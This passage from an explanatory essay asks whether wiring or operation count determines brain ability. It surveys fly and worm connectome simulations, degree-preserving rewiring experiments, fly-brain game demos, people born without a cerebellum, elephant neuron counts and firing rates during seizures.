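The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not affect MN9. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits another neuron that helps to drive MN9. In a real fly, Phantom may therefore increase MN9's activity by reducing Scapula's inhibition of that neuron. The map includes all the connections needed for this effect, but the model lacks background activity, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing.

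Another cell type, Usnea, shows a different limit. The model failed to predict that activating Usnea in living flies makes them extend the proboscis, and that silencing it weakens their response to sugar. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act more slowly and over longer distances than ordinary neurotransmitters. When they reduced the activity of a gene that Usnea would need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that the cell's effect depends on signals missing from the synapse map, although it does not identify the neuropeptide or its target.

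The model's predictions also depend on which neurons are treated as excitatory or inhibitory. In flies, glutamate can excite or inhibit, depending on the receptor, and the researchers assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. The model also wrongly predicted that 16% of the ineffective cell types would activate MN9, up from 1%. Changing the free parameter by 30% in either direction had less effect, lowering overall accuracy from 91% to between 85% and 88%.

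### Detecting motion requires more than the map

Detecting motion depends heavily on timing, because the brain has to compare the light reaching one point in the eye now with the light that reached a neighbouring point a moment ago. For this task, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues combined the wiring diagram with training in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024).

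A model of the part of the fly's brain that processes vision contained 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The connectome specified which neurons connected and the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types. It did not include how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types, which left 734 unknown numbers.

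To find these numbers, the researchers showed the network short film sequences and used gradient descent to improve its estimates of the motion in them. A second, smaller network turned the simulated neural activity into these estimates. It received only the activity at the current moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. The researchers used no recordings from real neurons in training.

The researchers trained 50 models in this way and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies of living flies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32 neuron types whose preference had been established by experiment. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, respond to the direction of motion, and that the cells feeding into them do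 not.

Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed:

| What the model had | Brighter or dimmer | Whether T4 and T5 respond to direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full map and training | Good | Good | Good |
| Full map, random values for the unknown numbers | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Training, with connections between individual neurons and their signs, but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
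| Training, with connections between cell types only | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The wiring alone was therefore enough to predict whether a cell responds more strongly to brighter or dimmer light, but not how the circuit detects the direction of motion. Training also did not make up for a coarse wiring map.

Even with the full map and training, the 50 models did not converge on a single solution. In one group, a type of T4 cell correctly preferred upward motion. In another it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the wrong solutions were only about 0.4% and 1.1% worse than the right one. The upward and downward solutions differed in how two types of input cell responded to light. When the researchers kept only the models with the correct preference for upward motion, those input cells also responded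 correctly. A single measurement from a living fly can therefore settle several questions that the map leaves open.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when a wiring diagram is most informative. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of individual neurons from only the task and a list of which neurons were connected. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Sparse wiring leaves fewer unknown connection strengths, and so fewer ways to do the task. When the predictions also used estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

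Real brains are sparse, which is encouraging, but these test networks passed signals in only one direction, while most brain circuits also have loops. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar address networks with loops in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025).

The need for training does not show that abilities depend on anything besides wiring. Most of the 734 unknown numbers were connection strengths, which are part of the wiring even though the map does not record them. The rest, such as how quickly a neuron responds, were properties of the cells. A connectome can therefore fail to predict behaviour either because it records the wiring incompletely or because something besides wiring matters.

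Other recordings suggest that models based on wiring maps are still fairly coarse. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin found that fly neurons with similar connections did not necessarily respond to similar images. Clandinin told The Transmitter that simulations might provide a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are less reliable for individual cells.

### Why the worm is still hard to simulate

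No simulation yet reproduces everything the roundworm *C. elegans* does, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and its wiring diagram has been available for forty years. Researchers published the diagram in 1986, after years of tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images.

A lack of computing power cannot be the reason. Updating each of the worm's 7,000 or so synapses a thousand times per second, at a generous 100 FLOPs per update, would take 7 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. A V100 graphics chip is more than 100,000 times faster. Researchers have for many years had far more computing power than they need to simulate the worm, but they do not know what to calculate.

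Gaps in the wiring map were part of the problem. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that the original reconstruction left a major gap in the connections of the ventral cord, a bundle of nerve fibres along the worm's body. Some earlier attempts to fill that gap had assumed, without good reason, that a few neurons were typical of the others.

But better maps have not solved the problem. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between neurons in the worm's head. They used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording the activity of the others, testing 23,433 pairs. For each pair, they measured whether the effect was excitatory or inhibitory, its strength and how it developed over time. The results differed from the predictions of models based on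 the worm's anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that chemical signals outside synapses were partly responsible for the difference.

Recent worm models reflect this difficulty. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core set of neurons that help control forward and backward crawling, and the model was fitted to recordings as well as anatomy. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* groups the worm's neurons using simulations that leave out signals outside synapses. These groups differ from those other researchers found in the measured atlas, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of neurons differ.

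Signals outside synapses are often neuromodulation, in which chemicals change how neurons respond instead of directly making them fire. These chemicals can change what a circuit does without changing its connections. For example, a hungry fly and a full one may respond differently to the same drop of sugar.

Carlsmith may well be right that these signals add little to the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. But a signal that takes little arithmetic to simulate can still have a large effect on behaviour, as Usnea seems to have on feeding, so researchers must know about such signals to build the right software.

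A connectome is also a snapshot of a single animal. It does not show how experience will change the connections, and the fly models of feeding and vision do not learn while they run. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) conclude in *Connectomes*, a review mainly about the fruit fly, that wiring diagrams are necessary but not sufficient for understanding how a nervous system works. They regard a simulation based on a wiring diagram as a hypothesis until experiments confirm it.

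### The complete male fly connectome

The map that Shiu and colleagues used covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls its legs and wings. In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which lets them follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces, which seven electron microscopes took a year to photograph. Software assembled the images into a three-dimensional map, and experts labelled the cell types.

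The map became popular online within days. Ferreira (2026), in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*, reports that Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, began the trend by using a simulation of all 166,700 neurons to move a fly in the video game Minecraft. Others soon had the simulated fly playing the shooting game Doom, trading bitcoin and parking a car. It also hit blocks in time to music in Beat Saber.

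A fly has no neurons for pressing a game's buttons, so the developers had to build an interface. In a version of Doom that the programmer Alex Wormuth described publicly, each frame stimulates sensory neurons, and a set of rules turns the resulting activity into moves. According to PCWPlus' *A Google lemodellezte egy gyümölcslégy agyát, és tudjátok, mit csinál most?*, two dopamine-releasing cells also receive a reinforcement signal when the player takes damage. As in any connectome-based simulation, developers also have to choose the equations for the neurons.

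The more an interface can learn, the less a good performance reveals about the fly's wiring. Suppose a developer records 1,000 simulated neurons while a song plays and trains a program to turn their activity into sword strokes. If the activity is different at each moment of the song, the program can learn which pattern comes before each block. The fly's nervous system would then act as a complicated clock, and many other networks would work just as well.

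In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) found that the real Beat Saber demonstration had a similar weakness. Its creator said it was overtrained on one song and did not work on others. It also made little use of what the fly could see. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. Some used a very flexible program trained on top of the connectome, and others used training to adjust the simulated network itself. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in such cases.

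An interface can even make up for wiring that comes from a different animal. Researchers connected a simulation of the 302 neurons of the worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They trained a separate network to turn the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the fly body walked realistically.

Predictions about particular neurons are better evidence, because experimenters can check them in living flies. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a simulation of the male nerve cord that predicted which neurons would produce rhythmic activity when a previously untested cell type, DNb08, was active. When researchers activated DNb08 in real flies, the flies' legs moved rhythmically, in a pattern different from walking.

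A game could also provide evidence about the fly's wiring if the developer gave a rewired network the same interface and training. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports mixed results from the first comparisons of real and altered fly wiring on artificial tasks.

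## What happens when the wiring changes but the operation count does not?

A small artificial network shows how much can depend on wiring when the operation count is fixed. Suppose the network has to recognise handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, a middle layer of 800 units, and one output unit for each of the ten digits. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the number of weights is

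784 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 635,200

At two FLOPs per weight, the network needs about 1.27 million FLOPs to classify a picture. With random weights it gets about 10% of the pictures right, which is no better than guessing. After training it gets about 98% right, and it still needs 1.27 million FLOPs.

Now suppose someone moves each output unit's weights in the trained network to the next unit along, so that the network answers "4" whenever it would have answered "3". It gets at most 2% right. The operation count is the same again, so a chip fast enough to run one of these three networks can run the other two.

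This example changes only the strengths of connections. With connectomes, researchers can also change which neurons connect, then give the same task to a model of a real brain and a rewired copy of that model.

### How to rewire a connectome

The simplest way to make a comparison network is to keep the number of neurons and connections the same and place the connections at random. But some neurons in a real brain are hubs, with far more connections than others, and a random network has no such hubs. If the random network performs badly, the missing hubs may be the only reason.

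Degree-preserving rewiring avoids this problem. It works as follows:

1. Pick two connections at random, say from neuron A to neuron B and from C to D.
2. Replace them with connections from A to D and from C to B.
3. Undo the swap if either of the new connections already existed.
4. Repeat this, usually millions of times.

A and C still have as many outputs as before, and B and D as many inputs. Hubs keep the same number of connections, but to different neurons.

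Rewiring also leaves the operation count unchanged in ordinary artificial networks, where every connection takes part in every update. This is not true of spiking models such as the one by Shiu and colleagues. Most comparisons with rewired connectomes use artificial neurons that do not spike, which makes them less like a brain but better for isolating the effect of wiring at a fixed operation count.

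### Addition and language with a fly's wiring

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the wiring of the male fly's central nervous system as a network for adding two numbers. The network has the fly's 166,700 neurons and 25,582,938 connections, each representing one or more synapses from one neuron to another. At two FLOPs per connection, one update takes about 51 million FLOPs, and the 64 updates for each sum take about 3.3 billion. The rewired copies have the same number of connections, so they need the same amount of arithmetic.

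The researchers made five swaps for every connection, which left only about 0.6% of the original connections. They used the connectome only to decide which neurons connect. In both the fly network and the rewired ones, connection strengths started out random, and training then adjusted all of them.

The task covered all 5,151 sums of two whole numbers with a total of 100 or less. The researchers trained the networks on 3,584 of these sums and tested them on 792 others. If 38 + 45 was in the training set, 45 + 38 was not in the test set.

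The network with the fly's wiring answered 92.77% of the test sums correctly, averaged over four training runs. The rewired networks averaged 67.93% over eight runs. Results varied widely between runs, but the worst run with the fly's wiring (78.79%) was better than the best rewired run (72.47%). The rewired networks had clearly learned something, because always giving the same answer would score 0.51%. Their wrong answers were off by only about 1.3 on average.

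The second task tested language. The network received two simulated sensations on a fly's legs, such as strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg. It then scored how well each of two sentences described them, one with the events in the right order and one with the order reversed. The researchers repeated this with the sensations in reverse order, which gave four scores for each test. The network passed only if both correct pairings of scene and sentence scored higher than both incorrect ones. Four scores can fall in 24 different orders, and 4 of these count as a pass, so a network that guessed at random would pass one time in six, or 16.67%.

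The network with the fly's wiring passed 61.59% of the tests and the rewired networks passed 44.17%, averaged over four choices of which neurons received words and which gave the answers. The fly's wiring did better with each choice, by 12 to 26 percentage points. For one choice, the researchers also tested 20 rewired networks, which scored between 37% and 59%, compared with 71% for the fly's wiring. When they swapped in the sensations from a different test, the score with the fly's wiring fell from 60.94% to 19.27%, so the network was using the sensations and not just the wording.

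Cho and colleagues also trained a network of 5,058 units in which every unit connects to every other. It has almost exactly as many connections as the fly network, so it also needs about 51 million FLOPs per update, but it passed only 8.72% of the language tests. This network tests the effect of wiring less directly than the rewired networks do, because it also has 33 times fewer units than the fly network.

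These results are good evidence that which neurons connect can matter a great deal even when the operation count is fixed, but the reason is unclear. In the fly, 30% of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction between the same two neurons. Rewiring reduced this to 0.5%. It also shortened the routes from the sensory neurons to the neurons that gave the answers in the language task, from about 2.6 steps to 1.4. Either change could explain the results, as could the loss of some other feature of the original wiring.

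There are also two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. First, all the language networks trained on the same four million words and symbols, so the experiment compares how well different wiring learns from a limited amount of training. The rewired networks might have caught up with more. Second, the researchers had settled on their training methods using the selection of neurons that turned out to show the largest gap.

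### Walking with a fly's wiring

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to what a fly's brain does. Its model, FlyGM, uses the connectome of a female fly's brain to control a simulated fly body. Sensory neurons receive information about the body and its surroundings, which passes through the network to the output neurons, and a small additional network turns their activity into movements. FlyGM first learned to imitate an existing controller and then improved by trial and error.

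The researchers trained several other controllers in the same way: one with a degree-preserving rewiring of the connectome, one with a random graph that had the same number of neurons and connections, and an ordinary layered network. They then measured how many degrees the fly's body pointed away from the intended direction.

| Controller | Walking straight at 3 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
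|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.57 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 5.90 | 11.00 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring, all connections equal | 7.77 | 13.55 |
| Random graph, all connections equal | 11.33 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 7.18 | 13.90 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the difference between 8.29 and 13.55 degrees. However, the full version of FlyGM includes how many synapses each connection has and whether it excites or inhibits, while the rewired network treats all connections alike. It is fairer to compare 13.55 with 11.00, the result for the fly's wiring without that extra information. The fly's wiring still does better, but about half of its advantage in sharp turns came from the extra information.

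FlyGM also gives each neuron a set of adjustable numbers, which represent properties such as how easily it becomes active. When the researchers removed these numbers and made all connections equal, the error in sharp turns rose to 13.23 degrees, close to that of the rewired network. In straight walking, the fly's wiring still had a lower error than the rewired network, at 6.59 degrees against 7.77.

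The random graph has the same number of connections as the rewired network, but it could not control sharp turns at all. Most of the difference between FlyGM and the random graph disappears in the rewired network, which keeps the fly's hubs but not its exact wiring. Comparing FlyGM only with the random graph would therefore have made the exact wiring look essential.

The comparison with the layered network does not hold the operation count fixed. That network has more adjustable parameters than FlyGM, but FlyGM needs more time and memory for each step.

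### An advantage that disappeared

A connectome can also look better than random wiring because of how researchers set up the comparison. Dhiman (2026) showed this in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, using Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system. The task was to tell which way an edge was moving.

In Dhiman's first comparison, a network with the fly's real wiring seemed to do better than one with random wiring. After five steps of training, its average error was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random network. Its average activity was also much lower, at 0.656 compared with 1.861. In a living brain, lower activity would mean fewer synaptic events and less energy use.

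But both networks had started from settings already trained on the real wiring, so the settings suited the network with that wiring and not the random one. The random network also lacked the fly's hubs. Dhiman corrected these two problems one at a time.

| Starting settings | Comparison wiring | Extra error of the comparison network | Extra activity of the comparison network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real wiring | Random | 0.184 | 1.206 |
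| Random, the same for both | Random | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Random, the same for both | Degree-preserving | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

The difference in error vanished when the networks started with the same random settings. The comparison network with degree-preserving rewiring was also slightly less active than the real one. Dhiman found similar results when testing five rewired networks, each with three sets of starting settings.

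The experiment shows convincingly that the original comparison was unfair, but it is weak evidence that the fly's wiring makes no difference. The networks were trained for only five or ten steps, far too few to show which would eventually do better. The rewiring was also light, since Dhiman made about 0.17 swaps per connection, compared with five in the experiment by Cho and colleagues. Each swap moves two connections, so roughly 70% of them would have stayed where they were. A network that keeps most of the fly's wiring should behave much like the fly's.

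Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, measured the same bias by rotating the visual model's wiring by 180 degrees, so that every connection pointed the opposite way across the visual field. A fly with this wiring should see about as well as any other, provided the rest of its brain accounts for the rotation. Liu calculated that the rotated network's error could come within 0.07 of the real network's, which was about 5.25. A network that detects no motion scores 5.77 on the same test.

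When the rotated network used the real network's settings, though, its error was 7.01, worse than detecting nothing. A network whose connections Liu had shuffled in space, destroying the patterns that detect motion, had an error of 5.74. The rotated network, though a good one, therefore ranked below a damaged one, and this happened in all 50 versions of the model that Liu tested. Retraining for 20,000 steps narrowed the difference but did not reverse the order.

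Like the digit classifier with its outputs shifted by one, the rotated network has nearly everything it needs for the task but fails because another part of the system does not match it. A low score after rewiring can mean either that the new wiring is worse or only that it needs different settings.

Even so, real wiring keeps some advantages in a fair comparison. Liu also modelled the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Its neurons form a ring, and a patch of activity on the ring marks the direction. The patch has to stay in place when the fly is in the dark. Liu tried 400 combinations of properties that the connectome does not record, such as how strongly the neurons excite one another. The real wiring kept the patch in place in 42% of them, and fully rewired circuits did so in none. When Liu chose the best settings for each kind of wiring separately, the real circuit scored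 0.88 for memory and the fully rewired ones scored less than 0.29.

In a third circuit, which learns to associate smells with rewards and punishments, the result depended on one unmeasured property. Memory was 0.09 better with the real wiring than with shuffled wiring when Liu adjusted the model until it learned well, but 0.09 worse when Liu required a certain type of cell to be as active as biologists think it is. Recordings from living flies suggest that these cells are even more active, and at that level the model with real wiring hardly ever learned. Flies do learn about smells, so Liu concludes that something is wrong with the model.

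### Wiring that works better than the fly's

The fly's wiring did better than its rewired copies in the tests of addition, language and walking, but a test of shape recognition gave a different result. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) connected a model of the fly's eye to the connectome of its brain. Signals travelled through the network for three steps, and a simple classifier then read the activity of the Kenyon cells, which are important for learning. Training could change the strength of each connection but could not add new ones.

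The network had to tell circles from stars. It trained on shapes in the left half of the visual field, and the researchers tested it on shapes in the right half. With the fly's real wiring, it was right 64% of the time. When each neuron kept its number of outgoing connections but sent them to random targets anywhere in the brain, accuracy rose to 70%.

Random targets are often far away, so this network would need much more wire than a real fly has. The researchers estimated the wire needed by multiplying the length of each connection by its number of synapses and summing the results. They then tested three more kinds of randomised wiring, whose totals were closer to the fly's.

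| Randomised wiring | What it has in common with the fly's | Accuracy on shapes, compared with the fly's wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets | Number of outgoing connections per neuron | Higher |
| Random targets, with some connections removed | Total wiring cost | Higher |
| Synapses shuffled between pairs of neurons at similar distances | Total wiring cost and the mix of connection lengths | Lower |
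| Synapse counts shuffled between each neuron's existing connections of similar length | Which neurons connect, as well as cost and lengths | Lower |

Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is an efficient compromise between accuracy and cost. This is true in the limited sense that it did better than the two alternatives with the same cost and the same mix of connection lengths. But the second network in the table was more accurate than the fly's while using no more wire. It had fewer but longer connections, so it also needed fewer operations. A fly might not be able to grow long connections as easily, because long axons need more guidance during development, but the cost measure does not include that difficulty.

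The model may also make long connections look more useful than they are. A signal had only three steps to travel from the eye to the Kenyon cells. With random targets, nearly every neuron was active by the second step, while activity in the real network spread more gradually. The researchers think this faster spread probably helps explain the difference in accuracy. They also tested only one network of each randomised kind, so a gap of a few percentage points could partly reflect chance.

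The same four networks ranked in the same order when they had to judge whether a picture contained more blue dots or more yellow ones. When they only had to tell blue circles from yellow ones, every network was almost perfect, so an easy task can fail to reveal the effects of different wiring.

*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) traces a similar advantage of random wiring to a particular kind of connection. Park simulated small animals that searched for food by smell while some of them avoided a predator. Each brain was a simplified fly connectome with 512 groups of neurons. Populations with different wiring evolved separately for 600 generations through small random changes and selection of the most successful animals.

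By the end, animals with degree-preserving rewiring were ahead of those with the fly's wiring by about 0.20 on a scale where each bite of food is worth 0.04. That comes to about five extra bites in a lifetime. (Averaged over all 600 generations, which was the main measure Park had chosen in advance, there was no clear difference.)

Park then found that only 0.012% of the output from smell receptors in the fly goes directly to the neurons that carry commands to the body, compared with 10.6% in the rewired brains. Each neuron has the same number of connections as before, but the swaps have created a shortcut from smell to movement that hardly exists in the fly.

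To remove this difference, Park made new controls that keep every connection leaving the senses or entering the command neurons and rewire only those in between. The fly's wiring and these controls did about equally well, with average differences of +0.002 and −0.074, both within the 0.10 margin that Park treats as equivalent. Whether random wiring beat the fly's therefore depended on which connections were rewired.

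Park also added the shortcut to the fly's wiring by swapping about a hundred pairs of connections. This raised the animals' fitness by 0.44, and it did so in all ten repetitions. In a later experiment, Park rewired connections at the same places without creating shortcuts, and fitness hardly changed. The brains with and without shortcuts began with the same number of connections, but mutations could add or remove some, so the operation counts may have drifted apart over the generations.

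A direct route from smell to movement is useful to an animal that mainly needs to turn towards food, but less obviously useful for other tasks. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, rewiring also shortened the routes from the senses to the output, but performance on the language task fell. That task required the network to remember the order of two events, and indirect routes and loops may help with that.

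### Wiring without training

Wiring can therefore make a large difference to what a network can do at a fixed operation count, as the first step of the objection to measuring brains in FLOPS requires. Random wiring sometimes does better than evolved wiring, however. Training also accounts for much of what most of these networks can do. Cho and colleagues' network does addition with a fly's connections, but training on sums set the strengths of all 25.6 million connections.

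A few networks could perform tasks with little or no training of their connections. Correig-Fraga and colleagues' network could already tell blue circles from yellow ones 92% of the time with the real fly's synapse counts. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed "genomes" produced networks that could recognise digits before any training.

Another approach is reservoir computing, in which researchers send signals through a network with fixed connections and train only a simple readout, which combines the activity of the network's units into an answer. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, using scan-based maps of the connections between human brain regions. The task was to reproduce the output of a formula that depends on the last ten inputs.

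Maps of 200 adult brains did better than their degree-preserving rewirings, by an average of 0.98 standard deviations of the rewired networks' scores. But the usual method of rewiring a weighted network changes both which regions connect and which connections get the strong and weak weights. When Bertamini and colleagues separated the two effects, which regions connect accounted for 0.70 of the 0.98, and the placement of the weights accounted for the rest. With two other methods of rewiring, the placement of the weights explained more than half of the advantage.

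Both are part of the wiring, so this does not weaken the case that wiring matters. But it means a degree-preserving control may not show which aspect of the wiring is responsible.

The same researchers tested maps from 524 newborns, whose experience of the outside world has had little time to shape their wiring. The effect of which regions connect was larger in these maps, at 2.28 standard deviations, and was nearly the same in babies born early and late. The newborn and adult maps came from different scanning and processing methods, so the larger effect does not show that newborns have better wiring than adults. The advantage also appeared in an artificial network with the same number of units and connections, most of them local and a few long, which did as well as the newborn maps or better. Each map has fewer than a hundred regions, so it does not show how individual neurons are wired.

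In *The Whale That Outswam Evolution*, Guragain, Kakalis and Godino-Llorente (2026) kept all the connections and changed only their strengths. One of their networks has 279 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and 2,194 connections, so an update takes about 4,400 FLOPs. They measured how well a readout could recover earlier inputs from the network's current activity, with up to one point for each of the last 50 inputs. With strengths based on the worm's synapse counts, the network scored 1.39. A search that tried 1,000 sets of strengths raised the score to 23.91 without changing the number of operations.

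A worm has no reason to remember a long series of arbitrary numbers, so the low starting score doesn't show that its brain is badly wired. The biological strengths were still a useful starting point, because searches that began near them improved the worm's network, while a search that began with random strengths ended at or below the original network's score. However, Guragain and colleagues tried the random start with only the weakest of their four search methods, and a better method or a longer search might have found good strengths from there too.

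## Does ability follow the number of operations?

Experiments that hold the operation count fixed show that wiring can change what a network does. To see how much the count itself matters, we need cases where the number of neurons, synaptic events or FLOPs changes. If ability simply followed the count, losing most of a brain's neurons would remove most of its abilities, and elephants, with three times as many neurons as people, would be far cleverer.

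### Brains with large parts missing

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain beneath the cortex, holds most of a person's neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) puts an average of 16.3 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cortex and 0.7 billion outside both the cortex and the cerebellum, which leaves 69 billion, or 80%, for the cerebellum. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) gives only a lower bound of 50 billion.

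A few people are born without a cerebellum. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant whose doctors discovered this only when she saw them about back pain. She had always had poor balance, had broken bones in falls and spoke in a flat, slurred voice, but her strength and sense of touch were normal. The other patient, a retired 70-year-old mechanic, had severely slurred speech and had left school after the fifth grade.

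*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who could not stand unaided until she was four or walk until she was seven. Her speech became intelligible at six. She was married with a daughter, and the doctors judged her mental impairment mild and her movement problems moderate.

These people can do far more than one might expect with a fifth of the usual number of neurons, but the loss affects them. Fiez and Stoodley call the idea that such people have normal abilities a "neuromyth", and write that every well-studied case involved problems with both movement and thinking.

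The severity varies widely. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) lists some people who had only movement problems and one who had only learning difficulties. Others had trouble with planning, language and social cues. The girl in its ten-year follow-up got worse in adolescence, but she also had a malformed cortex and still had parts of her cerebellum. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* describes a patient whose severe early delays improved over the years.

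Published cases may not be typical. Many babies with the condition die early, and people with mild symptoms may never have a brain scan. Leck and Pickett mention a man of 38 whose lack of a cerebellum was discovered only at autopsy.

Counting missing neurons also overstates the number of missing synaptic events. The cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells have about four inputs each, so they receive signals through about 2 × 10¹¹ synapses, at most 0.2% of the brain's total. Granule cells also send signals to other cells, so the cerebellum's full share is larger. Even so, a person without a cerebellum may be missing 80% of the usual neurons but a much smaller share of the usual synaptic events.

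Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's cortex to stop severe seizures. The child loses about 8 billion neurons, less than 10% of the brain's total, but probably a much larger share of the brain's synapses, because cortical neurons have far more synapses than the cerebellum's granule cells do.

Fiez and Stoodley note that language can survive remarkably well when a child loses the left hemisphere early, although that side usually handles language in adults. Granovetter and colleagues (2022), in *With childhood hemispherectomy, one hemisphere can support—but is suboptimal for—word and face recognition*, tested people who had a hemispherectomy as children. They averaged more than 80% accuracy in recognising words and faces, whichever hemisphere remained, but did worse than people with both hemispheres.

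A child's brain can lose about half its cortex without losing half its abilities. But the missing half was usually diseased and causing seizures, so many of its synaptic events may have been useless or harmful. The remaining hemisphere also had years to rewire itself, so these cases do not show what would happen if the number of synaptic events fell and the wiring stayed the same.

### Elephants and whales

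Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant.

| Neurons, in billions | Human average | Elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 16.3 | 5.6 |
| Cerebellum | 69 | 250.7 |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 86 | 257 |

The elephant's cortex has more than twice the mass of a human cortex but only about a third as many neurons. Its cerebellum has almost 45 neurons for every one in the cortex, compared with an average of about four in other mammals. The researchers suggest that the extra neurons help control the trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

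Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had earlier proposed that cognitive ability correlates with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. Elephants have three times as many neurons in these regions as humans do, and the researchers now conclude that only the number in the cortex sets humans apart. They still link neuron count to ability, but only by changing which neurons they count.

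Even a count of cortical neurons may not rank species correctly by ability. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, lists about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale and about 20 billion in that of a human. If those figures are right, this measure ranks the whale well above people.

These comparisons also assume that researchers can rank animals on a single scale of ability. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, elephants have good long-term memories but do worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors. Hands make tool use easier, and standard intelligence tests do not measure how well an animal controls a trunk.

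Neuron counts are a weak proxy for synaptic events here too. Judging by their low density, neurons in the elephant's cortex, including all their branches, are 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals. Larger neurons may have more synapses. If each elephant neuron had three times as many synapses as a human neuron and fired equally often, the elephant and human cortices would have about the same number of synaptic events per second.

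The elephant figure also comes from a single animal. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied between people by 100% or more. The elephant's total is so far from the human average that individual variation is unlikely to explain the difference, but another elephant could give a different ratio.

### Seizures, sleep and anaesthesia

Recordings from one brain in different states are a more direct test, because they measure spikes instead of counting cells. The wiring also has little time to change during the few seconds of a seizure.

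In an absence seizure, a person briefly stops what they are doing and does not respond to others. In *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons*, McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023) studied rats that have similar seizures. They trained 14 rats to respond to a tone in return for sugar water. The rats responded to 88.2% of the tones between seizures, 0.4% during them and 78.2% just afterwards.

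During seizures, the average firing rate of neurons in a region of these rats' sensory cortex fell from 4.5 spikes per second to 3.5. About 37% of the neurons there fired less throughout the seizure, 9% fired more, and the rest showed no lasting change.

A 22% drop in firing seems too small to explain an almost complete failure to respond. More likely, the spikes came at the wrong times. Neurons of every kind fired more rhythmically during seizures, in step with the large waves recorded from the surface of the brain.

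*Midline thalamic neurons show early hypersynchrony during absence seizures in mouse models* (Dulko, Kilianski and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from about 2,000 neurons in 26 brain structures. Average firing rates during seizures did not differ significantly from normal, but neurons in most structures fired together in a rhythm of five or six cycles per second.

Suppose 1,000 neurons each fire once in a tenth of a second, which we divide into ten equal slots. If each neuron can fire in any slot, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. If they must all fire together, there are only ten. Both cases involve 1,000 spikes, but the synchronised neurons can represent far less.

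Not every study has found synchrony. Meyer, Maheshwari and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous suppression of visual cortex during absence seizures in stargazer mice*, found that about 80% of neurons in the visual cortex became less active during seizures, with surprisingly little synchrony between them. They measured calcium inside the cells, which changes more slowly than voltage, so they may have missed synchrony within a single cycle. The visual cortex may also behave differently from other regions.

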